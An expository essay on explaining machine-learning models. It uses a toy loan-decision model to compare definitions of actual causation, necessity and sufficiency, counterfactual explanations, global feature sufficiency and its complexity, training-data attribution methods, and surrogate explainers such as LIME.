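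Halpern's modified variant lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. If we hold Ben's debt at its actual, high value, the model refuses him whatever his payment record. The outcome changes only if we change L and H together, so the cause is the pair, and each member is "part of a cause". Halpern gives the same analysis of a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have been enough to start.

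Halpern wanted stricter limits because considering imaginary scenarios can lead a definition to count bystanders as causes. In one of his examples, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead. The original definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. The updated and modified definitions both exclude it.

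Causes can also differ in degree. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, measure each feature's degree of responsibility. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other features that would have to change before the feature became decisive. They reject an earlier benchmark that treated a feature as relevant only if it was decisive by itself, and argue that when two true conditions are each enough for the output, both are relevant.

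| | But-for cause? | Original and updated definitions | Modified definition | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's late payments | yes | cause | cause | 1 |
| Ben's late payments | no | cause | part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Ben's high debt | no | cause | part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Either person's postcode | no | not a cause | not a cause | 0 |

The modified definition seems more useful for someone in Ben's position. A more lenient model might refuse people only if they have both late payments and high debt. It would also refuse Ben, but he could get the loan by fixing either problem. Under the original and updated definitions, each problem is a cause of the refusal with either model. Under the modified definition, each is a cause by itself with the lenient model, but only the two together are a cause with the lender's model.

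What counts as a cause can also depend on the steps inside the program. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, but people still say that she broke it and he did not. Ben's case is similar if the program checks late payments first and looks at debt only if there are none, because it refuses him at the first check and never reads his debt. Let D record whether the program refuses Ben at the debt check, so its actual value is "no". If we hold D at "no" and set L to 0, the program does not refuse him. His late payments are therefore a cause even under the modified definition, and his debt is not part of any cause.

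Two programs can therefore give Ben's refusal different causes even if they give the same output for every input. Halpern sees this as an advantage, because including a step in the analysis implies that we care how the result came about. If Ben only wants the loan, he has no reason to care which program the lender used, because he must fix both problems either way. But the order of the checks could matter a great deal if he accuses the lender of acting on a false record of late payments.

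*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) shows how to apply actual causation and responsibility to a classifier without knowing its internals, but an analyst who does so will miss this difference. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition of actual causation is the right one, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

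### Necessity and sufficiency

Ben's late payments were sufficient for a refusal but not necessary. According to *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2022), theories of actual causation share the idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Late payments and high debt each form a sufficient set with one element, which is why both seem to be causes.

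Watson and colleagues measure the two properties as probabilities. For a factor c and an output y:

- sufficiency is P(y | c), the share of cases with the factor that get the output;
- necessity is P(c | y), the share of cases with the output that have the factor.

The analyst chooses which cases to count, and this choice can decide whether the figures reflect what the model really depends on.

| | Sufficiency for refusal | Necessity for refusal |
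|---|---|---|
| Late payments, in the lender's records | 1 | 2/3 |
| Marked postcode, in the lender's records | 1 | 2/3 |
| Late payments, over all eight combinations | 1 | 2/3 |
| Marked postcode, over all eight combinations | 3/4 | 1/2 |

In the records, the postcode looks as important as late payments. When we include the four combinations missing from the records, the postcode's sufficiency falls to 3/4, the same as the share of all eight combinations that the model refuses. Measures of this kind can meet the causal-connection criterion only if the analyst varies the inputs independently.

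Pearl instead measures necessity as the probability that the output would have changed without the factor, given that both occurred. Half the people with late payments are like Ana and half are like Ben, so this probability is 1/2 for late payments, compared with 2/3 on the other measure.

Watson and colleagues defend their measure of necessity with an invented sample of 100 loan applicants. Of the 50 with a college degree, 5 get a loan, and of the 50 without one, 10 do. Only a third of the successful applicants have a degree, so a degree is hardly necessary. But measuring necessity by the share of people without a degree who fail to get a loan gives 4/5. They say this figure instead shows that lacking a degree is often sufficient for rejection.

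That is a good argument for questions about applicants in general, but it helps Ana less because the figure of 2/3 partly describes other people's refusals. She wants to know whether she would have got the loan without her late payments, and Pearl's measure comes closer to answering that question. Watson and colleagues account for this by letting the analyst restrict the comparison to people like her.

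Sufficiency alone is a poor guide to causes. If a model refused every applicant, any fact about an applicant would be sufficient for refusal. A factor may also be sufficient for only part of the output, such as the label but not the model's confidence in it. In an example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), a set of pixels was sufficient for an image's label, but the classifier's confidence in that label was only 0.04, compared with 0.757 for a fuller explanation of the same image.

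### Is one counterfactual enough?

Buijsman thinks a counterfactual explains an output only if it suggests a rule. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and someone says that the window would have survived a slower ball. This seems to explain the damage, but he thinks it does so only because listeners infer that a ball above a certain speed breaks glass. Most people cannot see what rule is suggested by saying that the window would have survived if the Earth were heavier.

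Defenders of counterfactuals could answer that a heavier Earth is too remote a possibility to count. The example of the dragonfly on the yellow shovel is harder to dismiss, because replacing the shovel is a small change that still gives a realistic image. But being told that the classifier would not have output "banana" if the shovel had been blue is baffling unless you also know that it tends to label mostly yellow pictures "banana".

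People may also infer the wrong rule. LORE, a tool that explains single outputs, gives a rule and some counterfactuals. In Buijsman's example, the rule is that the model denies a loan to a clerk under 26 who has no car and an income of 800. One counterfactual is that the model would grant the loan if the income were above 900. Neither covers an income of 850. The applicant might assume that 850 is too low, or that it is close enough to be worth trying, and the explanation would not show her if she was wrong.

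Buijsman cites several user studies in support. By his account, van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples as explanations of a system that recommended insulin doses. Some participants saw two counterfactual cases for each decision, with the most relevant variable highlighted. They did no better than people who got no explanation, either at identifying the factor behind a decision or at predicting what the system would do. Participants who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the system's behaviour.

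This is weaker evidence against counterfactual explanations than it first appears. One of the rules was that the system would have advised a normal dose if the patient had drunk one unit of alcohol or less. That is a counterfactual, and it fits Wachter and colleagues' format quite well. The study therefore suggests that stating a threshold in words works better than showing examples, and that people can learn the reason for one decision without learning how the system behaves in other cases.

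The other studies had similar results. Lim and colleagues (2009), and Lim and Dey (2013), found that people predicted a system most accurately after seeing the decision rules that explained why it gave its output, or why it did not give another. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that people generalise from collections of local explanations, usually incorrectly. This suggests that people will make up a rule if an explanation does not include one, but it is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals, because the participants saw Shapley values, a kind of feature score.

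Ana's case supports a moderate version of Buijsman's view. "With no late payments, the model would have approved you" is true and identifies what made the difference. But she could easily conclude that only late payments matter, and take on a large debt before she applies again. The rule "refuse if there are late payments or high debt" would prevent that mistake. She needs to know how far she can rely on the counterfactual, which doesn't require a rule that covers every applicant.

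*CHIME*, by Biswas, Corti and colleagues, describes a method intended to meet Buijsman's demand for one generalisation that covers both the actual output and an alternative. Paid volunteers name the objects and properties in the parts of an image that seem to matter to a classifier. An algorithm then infers a causal graph connecting these concepts to the classifier's output, and estimates the effect of each concept. The researchers tested the method on two image classifiers they had deliberately trained on biased data, for instance with the same background colour throughout one class. They found evidence that the explanations reflected the concepts behind the predictions. The explanations still depend on people naming the right concepts and on the algorithm inferring the right graph.

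### Explanations that guide action

Even a correct rule about the model may give bad advice, because changing one thing in the world often changes others. Beckers illustrates this with a lender that approves an application if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000.

A lender adds an applicant's income to five times her savings and approves her if the total is over 225,000. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 has a total of 200,000, so the lender turns her down. If her savings stay the same, she needs an income of just over 100,000. But suppose that savings equal an initial deposit, 2,500 in her case, plus 30 per cent of income. Then if she earned more she would also save more, and an income of just over 85,000 would be enough.

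Both figures are correct, but the higher one applies if somebody holds her savings fixed, and the lower one if nobody interferes with them. An applicant who hears only the lower figure might get a better job, spend some of her savings, and fail again. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to specify which variables must keep their actual values and which must keep responding to the others as before.

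He also shows that these distinctions disappear if the input features do not affect one another. Many methods assume this, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. They defend the assumption by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that people can use counterfactuals to look for errors in their data, and the assumption is reasonable for that use. If the lender recorded Ana's late payments by mistake, correcting the entry will not affect her debt.

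However, if the entry is right and she borrows money to catch up on her payments, H may change from 0 to 1. The model would then refuse her for a different reason. The original counterfactual correctly explained the refusal, since it described what would happen with her debt unchanged, but it was incomplete as advice. A lender needs to know something about household finances as well as its own model to give good advice. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies Halpern's modified definition to networks whose inputs influence one another in this way.

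Actual causes can guide action even when no single change would reverse the outcome. In another of Beckers's examples, the same lender approves someone with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000. Either his income or his savings alone would be enough. If he moved to a job that paid 200,000, the lender would still approve him, but only if he kept some of his savings. He has good reason to want to know this before he changes jobs and spends his savings.

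### What to tell Ana and Ben

A good answer to Ben might be: "The model refused you because you have late payments and high debt. Either one is enough for a refusal, so it would have approved you only if you had neither." This answer names the features that mattered, describes a change that would have reversed the decision, and gives enough of the rule to stop him from fixing only one problem. For Ana, the lender could cite her late payments and add that the model would have approved her without them as long as her debt stayed low. In both cases someone has to check the claims against the model itself, not only against the lender's records.

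Other questions about a single prediction have several true answers, and which is best depends on more than the model. For example, an applicant might be able to get a loan either by saving more or by getting a degree. Watson and colleagues' method lists the minimal sets of factors sufficient for the outcome, and they would rank these options by the applicant's own preferences. She may reasonably prefer a year of saving to the cost of going to college.

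A good explanation also depends on what the person already knows, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) includes this in its definition of explanation. If Ben knows about his debts but not that a lender has reported him for late payments, the late payments are worth mentioning first. People also tend to prefer unusual causes. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, observe that a forest fire needs oxygen as well as lightning, but that oxygen is less worth citing because it is almost always present.

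Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, points out that some people want to compare two real outputs rather than an output and an imagined alternative. Clinicians in one study of an intensive-care system asked to see past patients with similar symptoms but possibly different diagnoses. If Ben asks why the model refused him this year after approving him last year, the answer depends on what has changed since then, and it should include both problems if both are new.

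A lender that has several true answers can also choose the least embarrassing one. Suppose a model would have approved a woman if her income had been higher or if her race had been different. "Your income was too low" is a correct counterfactual explanation, and probably the more useful one for her next application. But it leaves out the effect of her race, which is her best reason to contest the decision, and a search limited to changes she could make would never find that effect.

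## Why does the model behave this way in general?

Someone who asks why the lender's model behaves as it does in general could want any of three things. An auditor may want the rule that links applications to outputs. A journalist who has noticed that the model refuses everyone in the marked postcodes may want to know why. An engineer may want to know why training produced this model rather than another that would have fitted the same records equally well. All three are asking about the model's overall behaviour, but each wants a different thing explained, so an answer that satisfies one may not help the others.

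| Question | What needs explaining | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| What rule links inputs to outputs? | The output for every possible application | The model |
| Why does a pattern appear in a population? | How often the model refuses people in a group | The model and the applicants |
| Why did training yield this function? | The parameters at the end of training | The records, the starting parameters and the training procedure |

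### The rule

The auditor's question is the closest to Ana's. In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) says that a local explanation shows why the model gave one output rather than another for a particular input, and a global explanation does so for every input. Watson applies Woodward's conditions to both. The rule "Refuse if L = 1 or H = 1" meets them for the whole model because it gives the right output for all eight combinations of inputs.

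Nobody can write down the rule of a large network so briefly. Researchers may fit a simpler surrogate model to it, or trace its circuits, the groups of internal parts that carry out a task together. They may also settle for less than a rule and look for the features that matter. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call a set of features sufficient for an input if fixing those features at their actual values also fixes the output, whatever values the others take. A set S is globally sufficient if this holds for every input:

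f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for all inputs x and z,

where the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from z.

L is sufficient for Ana, and either L or H is sufficient for Ben. For someone the model approves, only L and H together are sufficient. The smallest globally sufficient set is also L and H, since knowing those two facts about any applicant is enough to work out the output.

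Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set, whereas the number of minimal sets for a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features. They also prove that each feature in the global set can change the output by itself for at least one input, and that the features outside it never affect the output. L changes the output for Ana, and H changes it for an applicant with high debt and no late payments. The global set therefore satisfies the input-dependence version of the criterion for the model as a whole.

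The proof covers all possible inputs. On the lender's records alone, P and H would do just as well. A globally sufficient set also doesn't show how the features combine. For example, the more lenient model, which refuses people only if they have both problems, uses the same two features.

### Whether a model is like a law

Páez argues in *Axe the X in XAI* that the usual philosophical theories of explanation do not apply to a whole model. Most of these theories, including the four that Erasmus and colleagues apply to neural networks, are about explaining a single fact or event. A global explanation is about a mathematical structure with infinitely many input-output pairs, which Páez considers "akin to a law of nature". Adding a theory of how to explain laws would not help much, because philosophers do not agree about what a law is or how to explain one. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in a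 footnote that they could not solve the problems of explaining laws.

Some causal accounts do cover regularities, however. The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, and he extended this to kinds of event. To explain why struck matches light, we describe what the histories of all such lightings have in common. This works well for the refusals of people with late payments, which all go back to the same entry on the form. It works less well for refusals in general, because some of the people refused had paid late and others only had high debt. Their histories share a step inside the model, where the total reached 1.

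Woodward's account seems a better fit, because his generalisations describe how one variable changes with another and need not be laws. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) uses his account to explain models. It explains the output as a variable rather than any single output.

Later in the same chapter, Páez limits the comparison with laws, because laws have to be general, while a description of a trained model is a long list of facts about particular parameters, and the model serves only one purpose. That seems right, so the lack of an agreed theory of laws is less of an obstacle. A model is more like a machine, and people can explain how a machine responds to its controls without knowing what a law of nature is.

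Still, the rule explains only why the model gives the outputs it does. To explain why the model has that rule, someone has to look at the parameters or the training.

### Why local answers do not add up

If a global explanation answers the local question for every input, it may seem that we could make one by collecting local answers and averaging them. But averaging can remove the very thing we want to know. Suppose a model's output is

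f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂

and x₂ is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. Raising x₁ by 1 changes the output by

(x₁ + 1) · x₂ − x₁ · x₂ = x₂.

This change is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the average effect is 0. A feature that the model ignored would also have an average effect of 0, yet x₁ makes a difference in every case. Averaging the sizes of the changes would give 1, which would show that x₁ matters, but not that x₂ decides the direction.

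The same thing can happen with loans. In this example, a refusal counts as 1, an approval counts as 0, and half the applicants have high debt. The table shows how late payments affect the output under three possible rules.

| The model refuses people with | Effect of L if H = 0 | Effect of L if H = 1 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments or high debt, or both | +1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| both late payments and high debt | 0 | +1 | 1/2 |
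| exactly one of the two | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The lender's model and the more lenient one have the same average effect, although Ben would need different changes to get a loan from each. Under the strange rule in the last row, late payments seem irrelevant judging by the average, but they always change the decision.

Bassan and colleagues show how to combine local answers more safely. For every input, they list the sets of features that could change the output if changed. The smallest group of features that includes at least one from each of those sets is the smallest globally sufficient set. Changing L alone can change the output for Ana, and changing H alone can change it for someone who only has high debt, so the group must contain both L and H. However, this method needs the local answers for every possible input. With only the answers for Ana and Ben, it would give L alone.

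### The cost of finding an answer

Finding such sets exactly can take a very long time for a large model. Bassan and colleagues studied how hard it is to decide whether a model has a sufficient set of at most k features, either for one input or globally. They compared perceptrons, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as the lender's model does; free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees; and neural networks with several layers.

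| Model | For one input | For the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Free binary decision diagram | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Multi-layer neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A computer can quickly check a proof of a yes answer to an NP-complete problem, or of a no answer to a coNP-complete problem. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, neither kind can be solved in polynomial time. Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution means solving a coNP problem.

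Explaining a single prediction of a perceptron is easy because each feature's weight and value show exactly how much it contributed to the output. We can fix the features that contributed most, one after another, until the others can no longer reverse the result. Explaining its overall behaviour is harder, because even a feature with a tiny weight matters if some combination of the other weights adds up to just below the threshold. Checking for such a combination is similar to the subset-sum problem, the hard problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

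For decision diagrams and neural networks, the global task is easier because there is only one minimal set of features. We can find it by going through the features one at a time, in any order, and dropping those we don't need. For a single input, the order can affect the result, so finding the smallest set may mean searching through exponentially many candidates. With a neural network, checking even one candidate is coNP-complete.

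Despite these results, some global questions about neural networks are harder than their local versions. We can find out whether a feature is decisive for one input by changing it and running the network again, but deciding whether it is decisive for every input is coNP-complete. The results also describe only the worst case, and an answer that is easy to compute may not be very useful. Almost every pixel probably matters to an image classifier for some possible image, so the smallest globally sufficient set would probably be nearly the whole picture.

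### Patterns among applicants

The lender's model ignores postcodes, so its rule alone cannot explain why it refuses everyone with P = 1 but only half of those with P = 0. A journalist who sees these figures could reasonably suspect that the model penalises people for where they live.

Let q be the share of people in an area who have late payments. The model refuses all of them, and it also refuses half of the others because they have high debt. The refusal rate is therefore

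q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

The refusal rate is 1 in the marked postcodes, where q is 1, and 1/2 elsewhere, where q is 0. If late payments were equally common in both areas, the same model would refuse the same share of people in each. If the model ignored late payments, it would refuse half the people in each area. The difference in refusal rates therefore depends on both the model and the applicants, and a change in either could remove it.

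The journalist also needs a different kind of evidence from the auditor. Watson notes that anyone who can freely query a fixed, deterministic model can learn the effects of its inputs by changing them and observing the output. But querying the model won't reveal how many people in a postcode have paid late.

Changing a feature directly is harder when the input is an image, so researchers sometimes use statistics instead. Sani and colleagues generated images that could contain vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made an image more likely to have the label 1. Rectangles had no effect on the label, but they were associated with it because they appeared more often in images with circles. A neural network trained on 5,000 of these images predicted the labels of another 2,000 with 81 per cent accuracy.

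The researchers then gave a causal discovery algorithm the network's outputs and a list of the shapes in each image, deliberately leaving out circles. The algorithm, which infers possible causes from patterns of statistical independence, identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and attributed the output's association with rectangles to an unmeasured common cause.

The rectangles resemble the lender's postcodes, but the test is limited because Sani and colleagues knew how they had produced the labels, not how the network computed its outputs. The network could have learned to use the rectangles as a clue. Their method would also fail on the lender's records, where P and L always match, because it assumes that no feature on the list completely determines another.

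### What training explains

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a room gets cold and the thermostat turns on the furnace, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is a structuring cause because it explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace rather than doing something else. Similarly, Ana's late payments triggered her refusal, and training is a structuring cause because it made the model respond to late payments that way.

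This distinction further weakens Páez's argument. A training run is a particular series of events that leaves a set of parameters in a file. Causal accounts of single events can therefore explain why the file contains those parameters, even if the parameters describe a function with infinitely many possible inputs.

Buijsman gives facial recognition as an example. Some systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and the diagnosis was that their training data consisted mainly of light-skinned faces. More representative data reduced the gap significantly. Buijsman treats the shortage of dark-skinned faces as the answer to the contrastive question of why the gap was so large rather than much smaller. He gives no figures, though, and developers who improve their data may improve other parts of the system at the same time. A cleaner test would train the same system twice and change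 only the data.

Even that test may not explain everything about a model. On the lender's records, a model with a weight of 1 on H gives the right outputs as long as its weights on L and P add up to 1. That weight could be all on L, all on P, or divided between them. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the evidence fits only one explanation. More records would not help if P still equalled L in all of them.

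Suppose plain gradient descent set the three weights. For each record, it changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value. L and P have the same value in every record, so their weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant:

(w_L − w_P) after training = (w_L − w_P) before training.

The trained weights are 1 for L and 0 for P, so they must have been 1 apart at the start. The records explain why the two weights add up to enough to cause a refusal, and the starting values explain why all the weight is on L. If a developer had removed postcodes before training, that would explain it instead. Deleting records could not reveal either fact, because L and P would still match in all the remaining records.

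Páez concludes from the problem of identifiability that nobody can verify which of many equivalent models produced an output. That conclusion is too strong in this case, because the lender has the parameters on file. But the lender cannot learn from those records why training ended with those parameters.

### Removing data and retraining

Training-data attribution tries to measure how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example is in the training data and 0 if it is not. Let f(w) be some measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on a test example. They estimate it as

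f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1),

where f(1) is the measurement with all the data included. Each derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ describes how the measurement would respond to a tiny change in the weight of one example. MAGIC calculates the derivatives exactly by working backwards through every step of training.

Ilyas and Engstrom test these estimates by removing data and retraining:

1. Choose a random 1 per cent of the training examples and predict the model's loss without them.
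2. Delete those examples, train the model again and measure its actual loss.
3. Repeat this with other random deletions, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

A correlation of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means they do no better than chance. MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model trained to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of deleted data rose to 20 per cent, because the formula assumes that the effect of deleting several examples is the sum of their individual effects.

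Training usually involves chance, so the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that two runs differ only in their data. They can therefore ask how a specific model would have turned out with different data, whereas earlier methods predict how new models would turn out on average. *GUDA* (2026) compares an image generator trained on all the data with one trained without a whole group of images, such as those in one artistic style. It describes this as a comparison between models, not a causal counterfactual about an individual case.

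Later retraining tests showed that MAGIC has limits. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to a full run of about 30,000 steps, nearly half the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Even after they limited this growth, the scores' correlations with the retraining results were only 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance. For stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were at least 0.86.

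The rankings of individual blocks of text also had almost no correlation with the rankings from runs that used a different random seed, batch size or optimiser. Whole types of data had more consistent effects. After the researchers deleted all the worked examples from one stage of training, the model solved none of 200 new arithmetic problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. Deleting simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176 reduced the score only to 126.

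This is good evidence that the model needed worked examples to learn to solve the problems. But the worked examples had the same format as the test, so they may have taught the model the format as well as the arithmetic. A claim that a particular block of text was responsible would need separate evidence for each run.

The influence of a training example also depends on what people compare. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, studied an image classifier simple enough that they could calculate many of these effects accurately. The ranking of training examples changed when they measured the classifier's score for a label instead of its loss, and when they removed an example instead of increasing its weight. None of these rankings was wrong, so an engineer who asks which examples made a model behave as it does has to specify the behaviour and the alternative,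 just as Ana has to specify a foil.

### Matching text

Some tools only look for training text that resembles a model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes about 4.5 seconds per response to search 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) for passages that match a language model's response word for word. In one example, the system found training documents with the same wording as a model's claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair.

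Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting the documents as having a causal effect on the output. If hundreds of documents contain the same fact, deleting one would probably change nothing. Such a document is like Ben's late payments, which were enough for a refusal even though removing them alone would not have changed the decision.

Word matching can still find the right documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10 per cent when there were 50. BM25, a standard search method that compares words, performed well throughout because the facts contained distinctive terms.

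Yu and colleagues also tested attribution methods on an existing set of facts. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. They found a better way to calculate the gradients, which increased the fall for TRAK from 8 to 40 per cent. Deleting the documents that BM25 ranks highest can also reduce accuracy, but BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would rank the same documents highest for a model that had learned none of the facts. Like the employee who correctly guessed why the lender refused Ana, it fails the source version of the criterion even when it finds the right documents.

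## Simplified stand-in models and the charge of rationalisation

A surrogate model is a simpler model that an analyst fits to a learned model's outputs, either for all inputs or only for those near a particular input, so that people can read it instead of the original. Critics object that people then learn how the surrogate reaches its outputs, which may not be how the original does.

### A decision tree that imitates the model

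Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe the general recipe. To make a global surrogate, an analyst

1. chooses a set of inputs, which need not be the model's training data;
2. runs the model on them and records its outputs;
3. chooses a type of model that people can read, such as a decision tree;
4. trains the simple model to predict the recorded outputs.

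The surrogate learns from the model's outputs rather than from the correct answers, so a good surrogate will repeat the model's mistakes.

A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The training procedure selects the question that best separates refusals from approvals, then repeats this within each resulting group. In the lender's records, starting with late payments or with postcodes would produce exactly the same groups, so the choice between them could depend on which column is first in the file. Starting with debt would work as well, but the tree would then need one of the other two questions. If the tree uses postcodes and debt, the result is the "P or H" rule.

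At least four rules fit the records perfectly. An analyst can tell them apart by running the model on two invented applicants, both with low debt.

| Refuse people with | Fits the records | L = 1, P = 0 | L = 0, P = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| late payments or high debt | yes | refuse | approve |
| a marked postcode or high debt | yes | approve | refuse |
| any of the three | yes | refuse | refuse |
| high debt, or both of the others | yes | approve | approve |

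The lender's model refuses the first invented applicant and approves the second, which leaves only the top rule. A tree trained on all eight combinations of inputs would also find this rule, because P does not help separate refusals from approvals once it varies independently of L. The rules a surrogate learns therefore depend on the analyst's choice of queries as well as on the model.

The drawback is that four of the eight queries describe people unlike any in the records. This does no harm with a rule as simple as the lender's. But training does not correct a large network's outputs for such inputs, so those outputs may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. An early paper, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), showed that classifiers can behave differently on artificial inputs and so receive misleading explanations from two popular methods. *Unfooling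 Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* later proposed ways to detect this behaviour and defend against it, and evaluated them on several real datasets.

### LIME

One of those two methods, LIME, fits a surrogate to a single prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for cases where no simple model could imitate the original everywhere. It works like this:

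1. Describe the input as a set of components that people can recognise, such as the words in a document or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input, each with a random selection of components removed. In an image, removing a patch means turning it grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using no more than a fixed number of components.

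Let x be the original input, z a copy, and z′ a list of 1s and 0s that records which components the copy still has. The linear model is g(z′) = w · z′, and LIME chooses the weights w to minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where f is the model, D is a distance, and σ controls how quickly a copy loses influence as it gets further from the original. The explanation consists of the components and their weights. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees took less than three seconds on a laptop. A prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes.

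Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly classified 94 per cent of held-out posts, but the explanation for one post listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Because the classifier was not linear, LIME's linear explanation misdescribed how it worked. The explanation still gave the developers a good reason to distrust the classifier, and they could check the finding by deleting the words and rerunning the classifier.

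LIME also gives Ana the right answer if we treat her late payments and her postcode as two components of her application, like words in a document. Keeping or removing each component gives four possible copies. The model refuses the two with late payments and approves the two without them, so a weight of 1 on late payments and 0 on the postcode fits all four exactly. But the result does not show her the effect of debt, because she has none and so none of the copies includes any.

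Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge other limits. No selection of patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour covers the whole image. And if a model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing people the result.

### How wide to make the neighbourhood

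Ben's case is harder for LIME because no linear model can exactly reproduce a rule under which either of two problems is enough. He has late payments, high debt and a marked postcode, so there are eight possible copies. Suppose we run the model once on each copy, let the linear model include a constant, and use straight-line distance. Each component removed from a copy then multiplies that copy's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²).

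Removing Ben's late payments changes the output only in copies that also lack his high debt. Those copies have q/(1 + q) of the total weight, so the explanation gives late payments that weight. It gives high debt the same weight and the postcode 0. Under the more lenient model, which refuses only people with both problems, removing the late payments changes the output only in copies that still have the debt, so their weight is 1/(1 + q).

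| σ | Late payments, lender's model | Late payments, lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With a narrow neighbourhood, neither of Ben's problems seems to matter to the lender's model. This is true if he fixes only one, but he could easily conclude that nothing he did would help. With a very wide neighbourhood, the two models receive the same weights, so the explanation cannot show whether he must fix one problem or both. Ana's weights, by contrast, do not depend on σ.

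Changing the width can reverse an explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, then fitted simple surrogates within circles of different sizes around one point. The surrogate's weight on the first feature was positive in the largest circle but negative in smaller ones, where the surrogate agreed with the network more often.

They describe this as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage (how much of the input space the surrogate applies to). A smaller region usually allows a simpler surrogate, or a more faithful one of the same complexity. But a surrogate for a tiny region is of little use, because nobody can apply it to other cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend trying a range of widths for the region instead of assuming one is right. In one experiment they fitted 500 surrogates at each width, using different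 random samples, to see how much the weights varied.

The neighbourhood must also be wide enough for the question being asked. Ben wants to know why the model refused him rather than approving him, and the nearest approved applicant differs from him in two respects. If such applicants have almost no weight in the neighbourhood, the surrogate cannot explain that difference in outcome, however faithful it is to the model there.

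### The charge of rationalisation

People rationalise when they give respectable reasons that played no part in what they did. Critics make a similar charge against surrogates, which we can set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate uses a different algorithm from the model.
2. It sometimes disagrees with the model.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives people little understanding of the model.

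Rudin argues that the second premise has to be true. If an explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. She adds that if a surrogate agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and people who cannot tell which ones have no reason to trust any of them.

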